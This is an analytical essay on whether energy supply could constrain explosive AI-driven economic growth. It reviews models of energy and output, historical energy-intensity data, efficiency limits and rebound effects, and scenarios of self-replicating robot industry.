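A panel supplies energy that can go into making more panels. In the simplest version of Lemoine's model, energy displaces all other inputs to panel-making, and the energy payback time limits growth as described earlier, except that worn-out panels must also be replaced. With a payback time of one year and 4% of panels wearing out each year, growing the supply by 30% a year takes 30% of the energy, compared with 26% if no panels wore out. This version requires that energy can easily replace labour and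 machines in panel factories, meaning an elasticity of substitution above 1. If the elasticity is below 1 and panels are not productive enough, output per person declines, as it does with poor oil wells.

In Lemoine's other route, robots use energy to make both panels and more robots. Neither stock can keep growing without the other, but if both processes are productive enough, the two stocks grow together at a constant rate. This works even when the elasticities are exactly 1, and it needs no technical progress. He adds that a scarcity of energy for the robots would tend to stop the growth that models without energy predict.

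Many energy analysts look for signs of trouble in the energy return on energy invested (EROI), which compares the energy a source yields with the energy needed to obtain it. They fear a "net energy cliff", where producing energy uses so much of it that little is left for anything else. Lemoine shows that such a decline is possible but that EROI is a poor predictor of it. In one of his simulations, EROI falls to about 1.05 while energy becomes ever more abundant, because he measures EROI from year to year and the economy keeps reinvesting. Published figures of 5 or 10 usually cover a plant's whole lifetime, so they are not comparable with his.

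Faster energy growth does not by itself bring explosive economic growth. In Lemoine's robot economy, people still make the final goods, and output per person grows at the energy growth rate multiplied by

energy's weight in production ÷ (energy's weight + labour's weight).

If energy has a weight of 5% and labour 65%, energy supply growing by 30% a year would raise output per person by only about 2% a year. Lemoine's simulation of energy-fuelled growth, which uses panels without robots, gives 0.2% to 0.3%. If robots also did the work of making final goods, the same equations would let output grow as fast as energy and robots do. The possible growth rate would then depend on how quickly panels and robots can reproduce themselves, but his December 2025 draft does not yet include a finished calibration for that.

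## What the statistics show about energy use and economic growth

The models above differ mainly in how much more energy an economy needs to produce more. Researchers can estimate this from official statistics for most countries since about 1970, and for a few since 1800. But the fastest sustained growth in these statistics is around 10% a year, a third of the explosive rate.

### World energy use since 1970

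*Lotka's Wheel and the long arm of history*, by Garrett, Grasselli and Keen, reports that world output rose 4.5-fold and energy use 2.8-fold between 1970 and 2019. Energy use per unit of output therefore fell by 38%, or about 1% a year, and total energy use rose by about 0.7% for every 1% of growth in output. The 75-year figures given earlier yield the same ratio.

Energy intensity usually improves by about 2% a year, but the rate slowed to 1.3% between 2019 and 2024 before recovering in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. China accounts for much of this variation. Its energy intensity fell by nearly 4% a year before the pandemic, by 0.6% a year from 2019 to 2024, and by more than 3% in 2025. Part of the 2025 gain is the accounting effect of replacing coal with renewables.

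Nearly 200 governments agreed in 2023 to work towards improving energy efficiency by 4% a year by 2030, according to the IEA's *Global progress on energy efficiency picks up in 2025*. That would double the usual rate, but an economy growing at 30% a year would still need about 25% more energy every year.

Electricity use has followed output more closely than total energy use has. World electricity demand grew by around 3% in 2025, more than twice as fast as total energy demand and almost as fast as output. US electricity use did not grow between 2018 and 2023, but it rose by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, according to the energy analyst Koomey in *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*. Because robots and computers run on electricity, a fall in primary energy per dollar of output may be a poor guide to how many power stations an automated economy would need.

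### The cross-country pattern

*Energy and Economic Growth* (Csereklyei, Rubio Varas and Stern, 2014) compares 99 countries at different levels of income, using data from 1971 to 2010, to test whether the world trend reflects a general rule. It adjusts incomes for differences in local prices and counts firewood and other traditional fuels, because leaving those fuels out makes poor countries look more energy-efficient than they are.

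"Energy and Economic Growth: The Stylized Facts" found that a country with 1% more income per person uses about 0.7% more energy per person. This elasticity was about the same at each ten-year interval, and the fitted line did not shift downwards by a statistically significant amount. The paper concludes that world energy intensity fell because countries got richer and moved along the line, not because every country became more efficient over time. Energy intensity tended to rise slightly in countries where income did not grow, and it fell faster in countries where income grew faster.

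If the pattern held at any growth rate, with an elasticity of 0.7 and a constant population, ten years of 30% annual growth would raise energy use 6.3-fold, to about 130 TW, while output rose 13.8-fold. Energy intensity would fall by 7.6% a year, about four times the recent rate, because faster growth would bring the improvement sooner. For that to happen, firms would have to adopt within ten years the methods and equipment that separate today's poor countries from rich ones, and then go beyond what any rich country has done.

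The elasticity is also less certain than its stability suggests. Jakob and others found that energy use no longer rose with income in rich countries. When Csereklyei and colleagues applied the same method to a larger sample, they got an elasticity of 0.48 for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 0.40 for other countries. At those values, the same decade of growth would only about triple energy use.

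Other subsets of countries show the opposite pattern. Among ten European and North American countries in 1870, the richer ones used more energy per dollar. The United States, Britain and Canada largely drove this result, and early industrialisers still show a positive relationship between income and energy intensity today. England and Wales became more energy-intensive during the 19th century as they built an economy on coal. Chang, Choi and colleagues (2024) make the related criticism that most regressions on panels of countries assume energy use responds to income in the same way everywhere, apart from a constant difference in level.

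Countries' energy intensities also tend to converge, at an average rate of 1.4% a year. Countries that use unusually little energy for their income become more energy-intensive, and heavy users become less so. Britain was a heavy user for its income in 1971 and a light one by 2010, while its energy use per person stayed flat. Csereklyei and colleagues interpret this growth without extra energy as a move from one side of the normal range to the other, which a country can make only once.

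Energy use per unit of capital may be a better guide to an economy made mostly of machines. It fell by 0.8% a year between 1971 and 2010 in the 99 countries taken together. Garrett and colleagues' figures for 1970 to 2019 imply a fall of about 2% a year. The periods differ, but a gap that wide probably also reflects the difficulty of valuing the world's capital consistently.

### Economies that grew at 10% a year

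Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China each grew by about 10% a year for a decade. The growth rates in the table are rounded and could shift by a percentage point or so depending on the dataset and years used.

| Economy | Decade | Output growth per year | Energy growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1960–1970 | about 10% | about 12% |
| Taiwan | 1970–1980 | about 10% | 10–12% |
| South Korea | 1981–1991 | about 10% | 8–9% |
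| China | 2000–2010 | 10–11% | about 9% |

Energy use grew faster than output in Japan, at least as fast in Taiwan, and slightly more slowly in South Korea and China. The cross-country elasticity of 0.7 would have predicted energy growth of 7% to 8% a year in all four, after allowing for population growth. Actual energy growth was higher in all four, and much higher in Japan.

The decade averages also hide periods when energy use grew faster than output. In China, energy use grew by around 15% a year between 2002 and 2005, well ahead of output, as the country built steel mills, cement works and cities. In South Korea, energy use grew faster than output for most of the 1990s before the 1997 financial crisis.

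This is consistent with the finding that energy intensity falls faster in faster-growing countries, which describes an average over 40 years. These economies were industrialising, and their intensity fell later, as they grew richer. Japan's intensity was lower in 1990 than in 1960, even though it did not fall during the 1960s. The data company Enerdata reports that intensity recently fell by around 2% in a year in both Japan and South Korea.

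The industrial decades are probably the better precedent for explosive growth, because economies were then multiplying their stock of factories. If energy use again grew about as fast as output, 30% growth would need close to 30% more energy each year, as in the top row of the table in the opening section. But Japan, Taiwan and South Korea imported most of their fuel, which the world as a whole cannot do, so their energy use could grow by 10% a year while world supply grew much more slowly.

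### Which causes which

A close statistical link between energy use and output does not show whether scarce energy would have held growth back. Economists often look for causation with the Granger test. Energy use "Granger-causes" output if forecasts based on past energy use and past output are better than forecasts based on past output alone.

Hundreds of tests of whether energy use causes economic growth or growth causes energy use have not produced a consistent answer. Csereklyei and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Bruns and others, which found few robust results except that income causes energy use when the tests control for energy prices. This fits the familiar idea that people buy cars and heat larger homes as they get richer.

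However, the test checks only whether one variable helps predict another, which can mislead about cause. A utility that expects a new factory in two years may build a power station first, so energy supply rises before output even though the factory is the reason for both. The test also cannot detect a constraint that rarely applied. If suppliers have usually met demand at a tolerable price, energy seldom limited output, and the data contain few shortages from which to estimate their effects.

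The meaning of the 0.7 elasticity depends on the direction of causation. If output drives energy use, the elasticity measures how much more energy people choose to use as they get richer, at the prices they have faced. They might manage with less if energy were expensive. The useful-work models described earlier depend on causation running largely from energy to output, and these tests give them little support.

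### Garrett's fixed ratio

Timothy Garrett, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Utah, has proposed a much tighter link. In his theory, energy use depends on everything the world has ever produced, not on this year's output:

energy use now = λ × (sum of all past output)

Here λ is a constant, and the sum covers inflation-adjusted output from all of history. Garrett (2015), in *Long-run evolution of the global economy*, estimated λ at 7.1 ± 0.1 milliwatts per 2005 dollar for 1970 to 2010. Each $1,000 of output from any time in the past therefore requires about 7 watts of continuous energy use today. The ratio varied by only about 1% from year to year, although annual output more than tripled over the period.

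Garrett compares civilisation to an adult body, which uses most of its food to stay alive and little to grow. Past production built roads, cities and networks that need energy to keep going. Garrett and colleagues later extended the data to 2019 and expressed the relation in other units. They found $5.50 trillion of cumulative output, in 2019 prices, for each exajoule of annual energy use, give or take $0.21 trillion. Over the 50 years to 2019, cumulative output rose 2.7-fold, almost exactly as much as energy use.

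If energy use is proportional to the sum of past output, the yearly increase in energy use must be proportional to that year's output. An economy that stopped growing would still need more energy every year, about 15 exajoules more at the 2019 level of output. If energy use stopped rising, real output would have to be zero. Garrett and colleagues accept this odd conclusion and suggest that zero real output would show up as hyperinflation.

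Garrett tested the theory with a hindcast, a forecast of the past made only from earlier data. He assumed that technological change speeds up the growth of energy use, while the growing size of civilisation slows it down. From output data for the 1950s he estimated the strength of the first effect at 5.1% a year, and he held it constant. The model then predicted that in 2000–2010 energy use would grow by 2.3% a year and output by 2.8%. The actual rates were 2.4% and 2.6%. Garrett reported that the model's errors were 96% smaller for energy and 91% smaller for output than those from simply extending the 1950s trends.

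Those scores depend heavily on the forecast Garrett chose for comparison. Extending the 1950s meant predicting 4% output growth for half a century, based on an unusual post-war boom. For energy, it meant predicting growth of 1.0% a year. Garrett derived that figure from output by assuming the ratio he wanted to test, instead of using the measured growth of energy use in the 1950s. He also judged the model on only one decade, so the result is a single success.

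### Corrections to Garrett

In the preprint *Toward better understanding of energy in economics*, Hanley (2025) keeps Garrett's general approach but rejects the claim that the ratio of cumulative output to energy use is constant. Hanley rebuilt the series for output and energy use and extended them back 16,000 years with archaeologists' estimates. In the rebuilt series, the ratio fell from about 1700 until 1970 and has risen since. The period in which Garrett found a constant ratio begins at the bottom of this curve, where any curve looks fairly flat. The ratio rises after 1970 even when Hanley calculates cumulative output from Garrett and colleagues' own output series.

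Hanley also found an error in the early energy data. Garrett and colleagues' series puts energy use in the year 1 at 46 exajoules, a level the world did not reach until about 1902. Hanley estimates 5.5 exajoules for the year 1. Hanley also questions the supposed link between flat energy use and hyperinflation, pointing out that world energy use stagnated or fell in several years around the oil shocks, and inflation sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

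Some of Hanley's theoretical arguments are weaker. Hanley argues that the ratio cannot be constant because it averages the efficiency of 359 million firms, all of them changing. That applies to energy per dollar of annual output, which Garrett agrees is falling, but Garrett's constant involves cumulative output. Hanley also calls the zero-output conclusion a mathematical fallacy. The conclusion would follow if the ratio were constant, but it isn't.

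Newer figures support Hanley on this. In 2019 the ratio was already about $5.8 trillion per exajoule, 6% above Garrett and colleagues' average. With output at or above its 2019 level, their relation implies that energy use should have risen by at least 15 exajoules in 2025, but the IEA reports a rise of 8. Garrett and colleagues warn that their relation cannot explain single years, so this is not decisive. But totals from Garrett and colleagues and the IEA show energy use rising from 609 exajoules in 2019 to 655 in 2025, an average of under 8 exajoules a year, though the pandemic and differences in accounting affect the comparison.

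Even if Garrett were right that energy use rises in proportion to the sum of all past output, his rule would limit explosive growth less than its pessimism suggests. That sum was about 42 times annual output in 2019. Ten years of 30% growth would add another 55 times 2019 output, so energy use would rise only 2.3-fold while annual output rose 13.8-fold. The cross-country elasticity implies a larger rise in energy use. Under Garrett's rule, energy use would then rise nearly nine-fold in the following decade and eventually grow by 30% a year too. The rule is hard to believe for the first decade, by the end of which a huge new stock of factories would be running on about a sixth of today's energy per dollar of output. It is more sensible to conclude that a ratio fitted to 3% growth is no guide to 30% growth.

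### Outside the range of the data

Applying any of these estimates to explosive growth means extrapolating beyond the data. No country has grown at 30% a year for long, except when recovering from a disaster or opening up a resource such as oil. At 10% growth, output doubles in about seven years, which is short compared with the life of a steel mill but long enough to build one. At 30%, output doubles in 2.6 years. Most equipment would then be nearly new, which would improve energy efficiency if the newest designs used the least energy. The economy would also spend a far larger share of its output on construction, which would raise energy use. We cannot determine from past data which effect would be larger.

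Energy also became cheaper relative to labour over the period the historical record covers. Its share of the combined cost of energy, capital and labour fell from about 35% in 1800 to 11% in 2009 in Sweden, and from as much as 23% to about 8% in England and Wales. Stern and Kander attribute the fall in Sweden to an elasticity of substitution below 1. Explosive growth could push energy's share back up if the number of AI workers grew faster than the energy supply, and a relationship between energy use and growth estimated while the share was falling might then no longer hold.

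The mix of industries may matter most. A rich country can cut its energy intensity by moving into services and importing its steel, but the world as a whole cannot. According to the IEA, industry has accounted for around two-thirds of the growth in final energy demand since 2019, and its progress on energy intensity has slowed sharply. In China, the annual improvement in energy intensity fell from nearly 4% to 0.6% after 2019, and the agency attributes part of this slowdown to a shift towards exports and manufacturing, along with bad weather. If a modest shift of this kind can help slow improvement that much, an economy that spends most of its output on building more factories could plausibly see its energy intensity rise for a while, as Japan's did in the 1960s.

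## How far energy efficiency could replace energy supply

Better technology could lower energy intensity, the energy needed per unit of output, even while the economy builds many more factories. If the energy supply never grew, halving energy intensity would let output double, and cutting it by 80% would let output grow fivefold. Physics puts a firm limit on the savings for some materials, but for most other uses we have only engineers' estimates of what good design could achieve.

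### The least energy a material can take

Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes at least 6.6 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of iron, whatever the process. The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum like this, called the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, for turning raw materials into a finished one, and chemists can calculate it from standard tables. Aluminium binds oxygen more tightly, so its minimum is 29 MJ per kilogram.

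Binder compared these floors with the embodied energy of 123 materials, which is the energy that industry now uses to make them. Most of the floors are between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. The world's most efficient producers of iron and aluminium use at most about twice the floor, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

Published figures usually count the fuel burned in power stations instead of the electricity delivered, which makes the gap between actual energy use and the theoretical minimum look wider. On that basis, a kilogram of aluminium embodies about 76 MJ, or 2.6 times the minimum. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* puts the electricity used in smelting at roughly 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, which is 54 MJ per kilogram, or 1.9 times the minimum.

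The floor is a poor guide for some other materials. Eleven of the 123 have negative floors, so making them could in principle release energy. Copper often comes from sulphide ores, and burning off the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. But a copper mine processes about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, and crushing the rock uses far more energy than the chemistry. This energy use can rise as mines use up their best ore. Across Chilean copper mines, ore grade fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013 and energy consumption rose by 46%, although higher output may explain some of that rise.

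Recycling avoids the chemical step of extracting metal from ore, because scrap only has to be melted. However, scrap comes from goods made years earlier. If steel products last 20 years and output grows by 30% a year, the steel in products reaching the end of their lives equals about 0.5% of current production. An economy growing that fast would have to make nearly all its metal from ore.

### Practical savings by use

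Energy use outside the materials industries leaves more room for savings. *Engineering Fundamentals of Energy Efficiency* (Cullen, 2009) traced the 475 exajoules the world used in 2005 from fuel to final service. It separated conversion devices, such as engines and burners, from "passive systems", such as houses and car bodies, where the energy ends up as low-temperature heat. Cullen then used engineering models to estimate how much less energy each passive system could use while providing the same service. Cullen, Allwood and Borgstein later published this work as *Reducing energy demand* (2011).

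| Passive system | Energy use in 2005 (exajoules) | Practical saving |
|---|---|---|
| Heated rooms | 72 | 98% |
| Appliances | 88 | 67% |
| Industrial furnaces | 67 | 62% |
| Motor-driven systems | 56 | 59% |
| Industrial steam | 31 | 66% |
| Cars | 40 | 91% |
| Trucks | 38 | 54% |
| Ships | 10 | 63% |
| **All buildings** | 215 | 83% |
| **All factories** | 154 | 62% |
| **All vehicles** | 106 | 70% |
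| **Total** | 475 | 73% |

"Practical" here means that engineers know how to do it. The average car in Cullen's model weighs 1.3 tonnes, and his efficient car weighs 0.3 tonnes including passengers. The efficient car also has a quarter of the air drag and the tyres of a record-breaking experimental vehicle. The buildings need 300 millimetres of wall insulation and triple glazing, and their occupants need to cook with lids on their saucepans, according to New Scientist's *Efficiency could cut world energy use over 70 per cent* (2011). Cullen did not estimate costs, and he notes that the world has typically achieved less than the technical potential.

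The biggest savings are in buildings and cars, which mostly serve people's comfort and travel. An economy focused on building more factories would depend more on the 62% saving in factories, which would allow 2.6 times the output from the same energy. Even that may be optimistic, since Cullen says that industry has already adopted many of the simplest measures and that long-lived equipment slows the rest.

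Conversion devices have more room for improvement in theory. Cullen calculates that they turn only 11% of primary energy into useful energy, and that passive systems then use only 27% of that to deliver the final service. The overall efficiency is therefore 3%, so a perfect system could do more than 30 times as much with the same energy. But Cullen thinks conversion devices are unlikely to get anywhere near their tenfold potential soon.

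### Electrification as a one-off gain

Conversion devices waste so much energy partly because many of them burn fuel, unlike solar panels and electric motors. In Part 1 of his series, Binder models an electrified US economy by replacing every three units of fossil fuel that industries buy with one unit of electricity, which raises total electricity demand by 42%.

These two numbers imply that industries were using about 1.26 units of fuel for every unit of electricity. Electrification therefore cuts the energy delivered to them from 2.26 units to 1.42, or by 37%. If solar panels also replaced power stations that burned three units of fuel for each unit of electricity, primary energy would fall by two-thirds, the upper bound given in the opening section.

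Binder justifies the 3:1 ratio by the greater efficiency of electric motors over combustion engines, which is a good reason for vehicles and machinery but a weaker one for heat. Heat accounted for 233 of the 475 exajoules in Cullen's data, and motion for 175. A heat pump can deliver several units of heat to a building for each unit of electricity, but it cannot reach the temperature of a cement kiln or a blast furnace. Kilns also already turn much of their fuel's energy into useful heat. The 3:1 ratio is therefore probably too high for the heavy industries that would lead an industrial expansion.

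After a switch to electric motors, improving the motors can save little more energy, because good ones already turn more than 90% of their electricity into motion.

### How many years of growth a saving buys

The table converts each saving into the number of years of 30% growth it could support with no increase in energy supply.

| Improvement | Output from the same energy | Years of 30% growth |
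|---|---|---|
| Halving the energy used to make a material | 2 times | 2.6 |
| Cullen's practical savings in factories | 2.6 times | 3.7 |
| Replacing fuel with electricity at 3:1 everywhere | 3 times | 4.2 |
| Cullen's practical savings in all passive systems | 3.7 times | 5.0 |
| A fivefold improvement | 5 times | 6.1 |
| Conversion devices at their theoretical limit | 9 times | 8.4 |
| Everything at Cullen's limits | over 30 times | 13 |

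A fivefold improvement in energy efficiency would support economic growth at today's 3.1% a year for more than 50 years without more energy supply. At 30% a year, it would last about six years. Even Cullen's 30-fold limit, which no engineer could reach, would support 30% growth for only 13 years.

Efficiency is more useful alongside a growing energy supply. If the fivefold saving arrived gradually over ten years, output could rise 13.8-fold while energy use rose only 2.8-fold, or about 11% a year. That is much closer than 30% a year to the growth in China's energy use, which was about 9% a year for a decade. But once the saving had run out, energy supply would have to grow as fast as output.

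Fast growth would make some of this easier, because most equipment would be nearly new and engineers would have few old factories to refit.

Fast growth would make energy efficiency a worse investment. Insulation that repays its cost in ten years earns about 10% a year. An economy that grows 30% a year by reinvesting its output must earn at least 30% on its machines, so investors would rather buy another machine. The same applies to more efficient smelters, which generally need extra equipment to recover heat. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder concludes that a fast-growing economy should build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. When his model can use production methods from different periods, it selects the oldest available methods, some from 1947, for many heavy industrial goods because they need less capital. Older plants also generally burned more fuel per tonne. If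 energy became very expensive, efficient equipment would pay for itself sooner and investment would shift toward it, but the economy would then already be short of energy.

### The rebound effect

People often respond to an efficiency gain by using more energy than engineers predicted. A driver whose car becomes cheaper to run may drive further or spend the money saved on a flight, and firms with lower energy bills can cut their prices and sell more. Economists call the share of the expected saving that is lost the rebound effect, so a rebound of 100% means that no energy is saved. In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case, now known as the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of coal often led people to burn more of it. *How large is the economy-wide rebound effect?* (Stern, 2020) defines the economy-wide rebound to also include changes in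 the energy used to make other goods.

Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 21 studies that used computable general equilibrium models, which simulate all the markets in an economy at once. On average, 58% of the expected energy savings were lost to rebound (median 55%), so an improvement expected to save 10% of energy would save about 4%. In slides on the same work, Brockway and Sorrell (2021) give a mean rebound of 65% for the 14 studies of producers and 55% for the seven studies of consumers. These figures imply an overall mean of about 62%, not 58%, so one of the numbers must be slightly off. Twelve studies that used other methods averaged around 60%.

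These results come mostly from simulations. *Why ‘rebound effects’ may cut energy savings in half* (2021), the University of Sussex's summary of the review for general readers, calls economy-wide rebound "extremely difficult to measure". Studies also vary a lot in their methods and assumptions, although most of the results point the same way. Brockway and colleagues think a large rebound could explain why energy use and output have risen together for so long. They warn that many global energy scenarios leave out its causes and may therefore underestimate future demand.

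The savings in the table should not be cut by 58%, though, because part of the rebound is extra output, which is the purpose of greater efficiency in a growing economy. If the energy supply were fixed, total use could not rebound, and the price of energy would rise until demand matched supply. The rebound would then reduce output growth only to the extent that cheap energy services shifted spending towards energy-intensive goods. Where supply can expand, however, the rebound is a good reason to doubt forecasts in which efficiency makes energy demand fall while the economy booms.

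*The Rise of AI*, a study by the American energy think tank NCEA, applies similar reasoning to AI and claims that the wealth AI creates will raise energy use far more than running the AI does. If energy use followed the cross-country pattern described in the previous section, ten years of 30% growth would add over 100 TW, while an AI workforce the size of the human one would draw about 1.6 TW. The claim is therefore plausible for explosive growth, although a much larger economy would probably also run many more AI workers.

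### Growth in software and services

An economy can also save energy by changing what it produces. If it grew mainly in software and entertainment, steel and cement production could in principle stay flat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect AI to separate growth from energy use by removing waste. In their example, planning better routes for cargo ships would take a tiny fraction of the energy that poor routes waste. But they also expect higher demand to absorb the savings (the Jevons paradox) unless society limits energy use, and their curves are illustrations that aren't based on data. Ships used only about 2% of the energy in Cullen's accounts, so even perfect routing would save little of the total.

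The arithmetic of growth is a bigger obstacle. Jones and Tonetti attribute a third of US GDP to computer work. If nothing else grew, that third would have to grow by 90% in a year to raise total GDP by 30%. They estimate that automating all computer work perfectly would raise output by just under a fifth, which is less than one year of explosive growth.

That estimate depends heavily on a low elasticity of substitution between physical and digital goods. If people were happy to replace larger homes and foreign holidays with virtual ones, digital output could keep its value and grow for much longer. We have little evidence on how much of this substitution people would accept, because no economy has offered digital goods in such quantities. Running the AI systems that produced those goods would also take electricity.

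### An economy that builds factories

An economy growing through robots and factories would probably use more energy per dollar of output, unlike one growing through software. In Part 1, Binder finds that the fastest-growing economy would be weighted heavily towards machinery and metals. In Part 3, he also removes offices and many business services, since robots do not need them. The remaining sectors use more energy per dollar. He estimates that industries producing capital goods use 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the average industry, but this is a rough figure from an appendix that he says he wrote with heavy AI assistance.

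Investment has averaged about 25% of world output. If it rose to 60%, and each kind of production used as much energy per dollar as it does now, Binder's range implies that average energy intensity would rise by 23% to 47%. That would cancel 0.8 to 1.5 years of the growth that efficiency could support. If the economy reinvested everything, energy intensity would rise by 50% to 100%, cancelling 1.5 to 2.6 years of growth. Halving the energy used to make every material would add about 2.6 years.

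## Scenarios in which robots build robots and power plants

An economy that mostly builds factories would use a lot of energy, but some of those factories could make solar panels, turbines and transformers. People who expect an "industrial explosion", in which automated industry grows by building more of itself, assume that they would.

### Factories that copy themselves

As early as 1980, a NASA study group designed a solar-powered factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself. It would start with about 100 tonnes of machinery from Earth, dig its raw materials out of the lunar soil and make its first copy in about a year. If every copy did the same, there would be about 1,000 factories after ten years.

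In 1995, Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed machines that would run on desert sunlight and use ordinary dirt and air as raw materials to build more machines and solar collectors, until the system was large enough to matter for the world's energy supply. The growth rate of such a system depends heavily on its energy payback time, which is the time it takes to generate the energy used to build both the collectors and the machines.

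In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman considers what would follow if AI could do everything the most productive people can on the power a human brain uses, about 20 watts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 20 watts costs a fifth of a cent an hour. A worker who earns $50 an hour costs 25,000 times as much, so anyone who owned such an AI would willingly outbid almost every other user of electricity.

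In Shulman's hypothetical, AI itself would also need little power. At 20 watts each, an AI workforce the size of the human one would draw 0.07 TW, or about 2% of the world's electricity use, instead of the 1.6 TW calculated earlier. Mines, smelters and robots would then account for nearly all the extra demand, and more efficient computing would not reduce their power use.

### Three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the scenario into stages and try to estimate the speed of each. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research institute, and call it a rough research note. They expect the industrial explosion to start after AI has automated most cognitive work, because physical tasks are more varied and there is less data on how people do them.

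At first people would still do the physical work, perhaps wearing cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and instruct them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make individual workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, since the best workers and firms today are roughly that much more productive than the average. Office workers moving into manual jobs could double output again. Multiplying these gains gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to a tenfold rise in physical output.

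That tenfold rise would probably need more machines and more energy than the estimate includes. If the gains were equivalent to twelve times as much labour working with the same machines, output would be 5.7 times as high under Erdil and Besiroglu's production function. If output rose tenfold, energy use would be about five times today's, or roughly 100 TW, based on the cross-country pattern. Better-run factories would waste less energy, but Davidson and Hadshar do not say where the rest of the energy would come from.

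In the next stage, robots take over the physical work. A network of factories would reproduce as a whole by making the parts for its own machines, without any single robot copying itself. Many of the first robots would be humanoid, because existing equipment suits human bodies, and more specialised machines would follow. In the last stage, nanotechnology, tiny machines build things from very small pieces. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to be faster still because small things, such as bacteria, generally reproduce faster than large ones.

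### How soon the robots would double

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed in two ways, both of which assume today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour to control it.

Davidson and Hadshar put more trust in the method that compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce new equipment worth as much. Skilled AI management might cut that time by a factor of two to four. After other adjustments, Davidson and Hadshar settle on roughly a year or less.

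Value added is a factory's sales minus what it buys from other firms, including electricity, so the $2.6 trillion already allows for manufacturers' power bills at today's prices. But the $5.4 trillion leaves out the power stations, grids and mines that supply manufacturers, and a self-reproducing system would have to double those as well. Power companies need much more equipment per dollar of value added than manufacturers do, so including them would lengthen the doubling time. When a commenter raised the cost of resources, a co-author replied that the estimate covers it because the value added could take the form of new mines. That is right only if mines and power stations produce value added equal to their own worth as quickly as factories do.

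The other estimate is of how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average speed would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, partly because nobody could build the necessary factories in a few weeks. They then shorten it because AI would replace the human planners and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

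The robot's own electricity hardly affects this sum. A robot drawing one kilowatt all year would use about $900 of power. Owners would have to recover the cost of a power station much faster than they do now. Under a rule that Davidson and Hadshar apply to factories, the annual charge rises tenfold if owners normally spread a cost over ten years and the economy doubles every year. By the same rule, the charge for a power station with a 30-year life would rise 30-fold. That would take the robot's bill to about $26,000, a ninth of the $240,000 it could earn. However, the $240,000 applies to the first robots. As robots multiplied, the price of their work would fall, while the price of electricity would rise if supply lagged behind.

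Both estimates put the doubling time at about a year, although the appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades". The difference matters for the 30% threshold, because doubling every year is 100% annual growth, doubling every two years is 41%, and doubling every three years is 26%. Binder also gets roughly annual doubling, using US input-output tables.

### Faster with practice

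Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. Davidson and Hadshar assume that when robots become half as costly to make, the robot population grows twice as fast. They have no reliable data on robots, so they look at how many times other industries had to double production to halve their costs. The economy as a whole took three doublings, and they expect robots to take one to five. Their sources give a range of two to ten for energy industries.

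The table shows how long a thousandfold expansion would take if the doubling time starts at one year and growth speeds up each time costs halve.

| Doublings needed to halve costs | Where the figure comes from | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fastest case for robots | 2.0 |
| 2 | Fastest energy industries | 3.9 |
| 3 | Whole economy | 5.4 |
| 5 | Slowest case for robots | 7.5 |
| 10 | Slowest energy industries | 10 |

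Every row of the table shows growth far above the 30% threshold, so learning affects how fast growth becomes more than whether it counts as explosive. But robots and power plants have to expand together, and power plant production may improve more slowly with experience. Davidson and Hadshar warn more generally that any equipment with a less favourable learning curve could hold back everything else if nothing could replace it.

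Halving a robot's cost would not necessarily halve the energy needed to make it. The best metal producers already use fairly close to the minimum energy physically possible, so robots would have to contain less metal to take much less energy to make.

### The top speed and the energy ceiling

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the fastest conceivable doubling time. Two fruit flies can become about 200 in eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day. Rats, which are smarter and stronger, double in about six weeks.

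They then check whether robots could reach such speeds before the energy supply limits their number. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach Earth. If 5% of that ran robots as efficient as the human body, which uses 100 watts, there could be 100 trillion of them. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots exist so far, which leaves room for a billionfold expansion. If costs halve with every three doublings of cumulative production, that expansion would shorten the doubling time a thousandfold, from a year to a few hours. Their slowest assumption gives a few days, and their fastest gives less than a second, which mostly shows how little this kind of extrapolation can be trusted so far out.

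The billionfold figure depends on counting from today's handful of humanoid robots. The power supply starts at 21 TW and can grow only about 480-fold before it reaches the same ceiling of 10,000 TW. If doubling times depended on practice at building the whole industrial system, including power plants, the three-doublings assumption would shorten them about eightfold, from a year to around seven weeks. That is close to the doubling time of a rat population and much longer than that of fruit flies. The assumption of 100 watts per robot is also generous, because it covers only the robot's body. The world now uses about 2,500 watts of primary energy per person, most of it in buildings, vehicles and industry.

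Elsewhere, the paper mentions energy only in passing, as something the explosion would supply in abundance and in a footnote that allows for energy use to rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Neither estimate of the initial doubling time includes the time or energy needed to build power plants.

Davidson discussed the subject again with the philosopher Will MacAskill in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, released on the institute's podcast, *ForeCast*, in January 2026. The later stages are now called "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing". They discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits set by natural resources. For energy supply to double weekly, a power system would have to generate as much energy as was used to build it within ten days, even if all its output went into building more power systems. At that pace, supply would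 grow from today's level to 10,000 TW in about nine weeks.

### Solar panels as the slowest step

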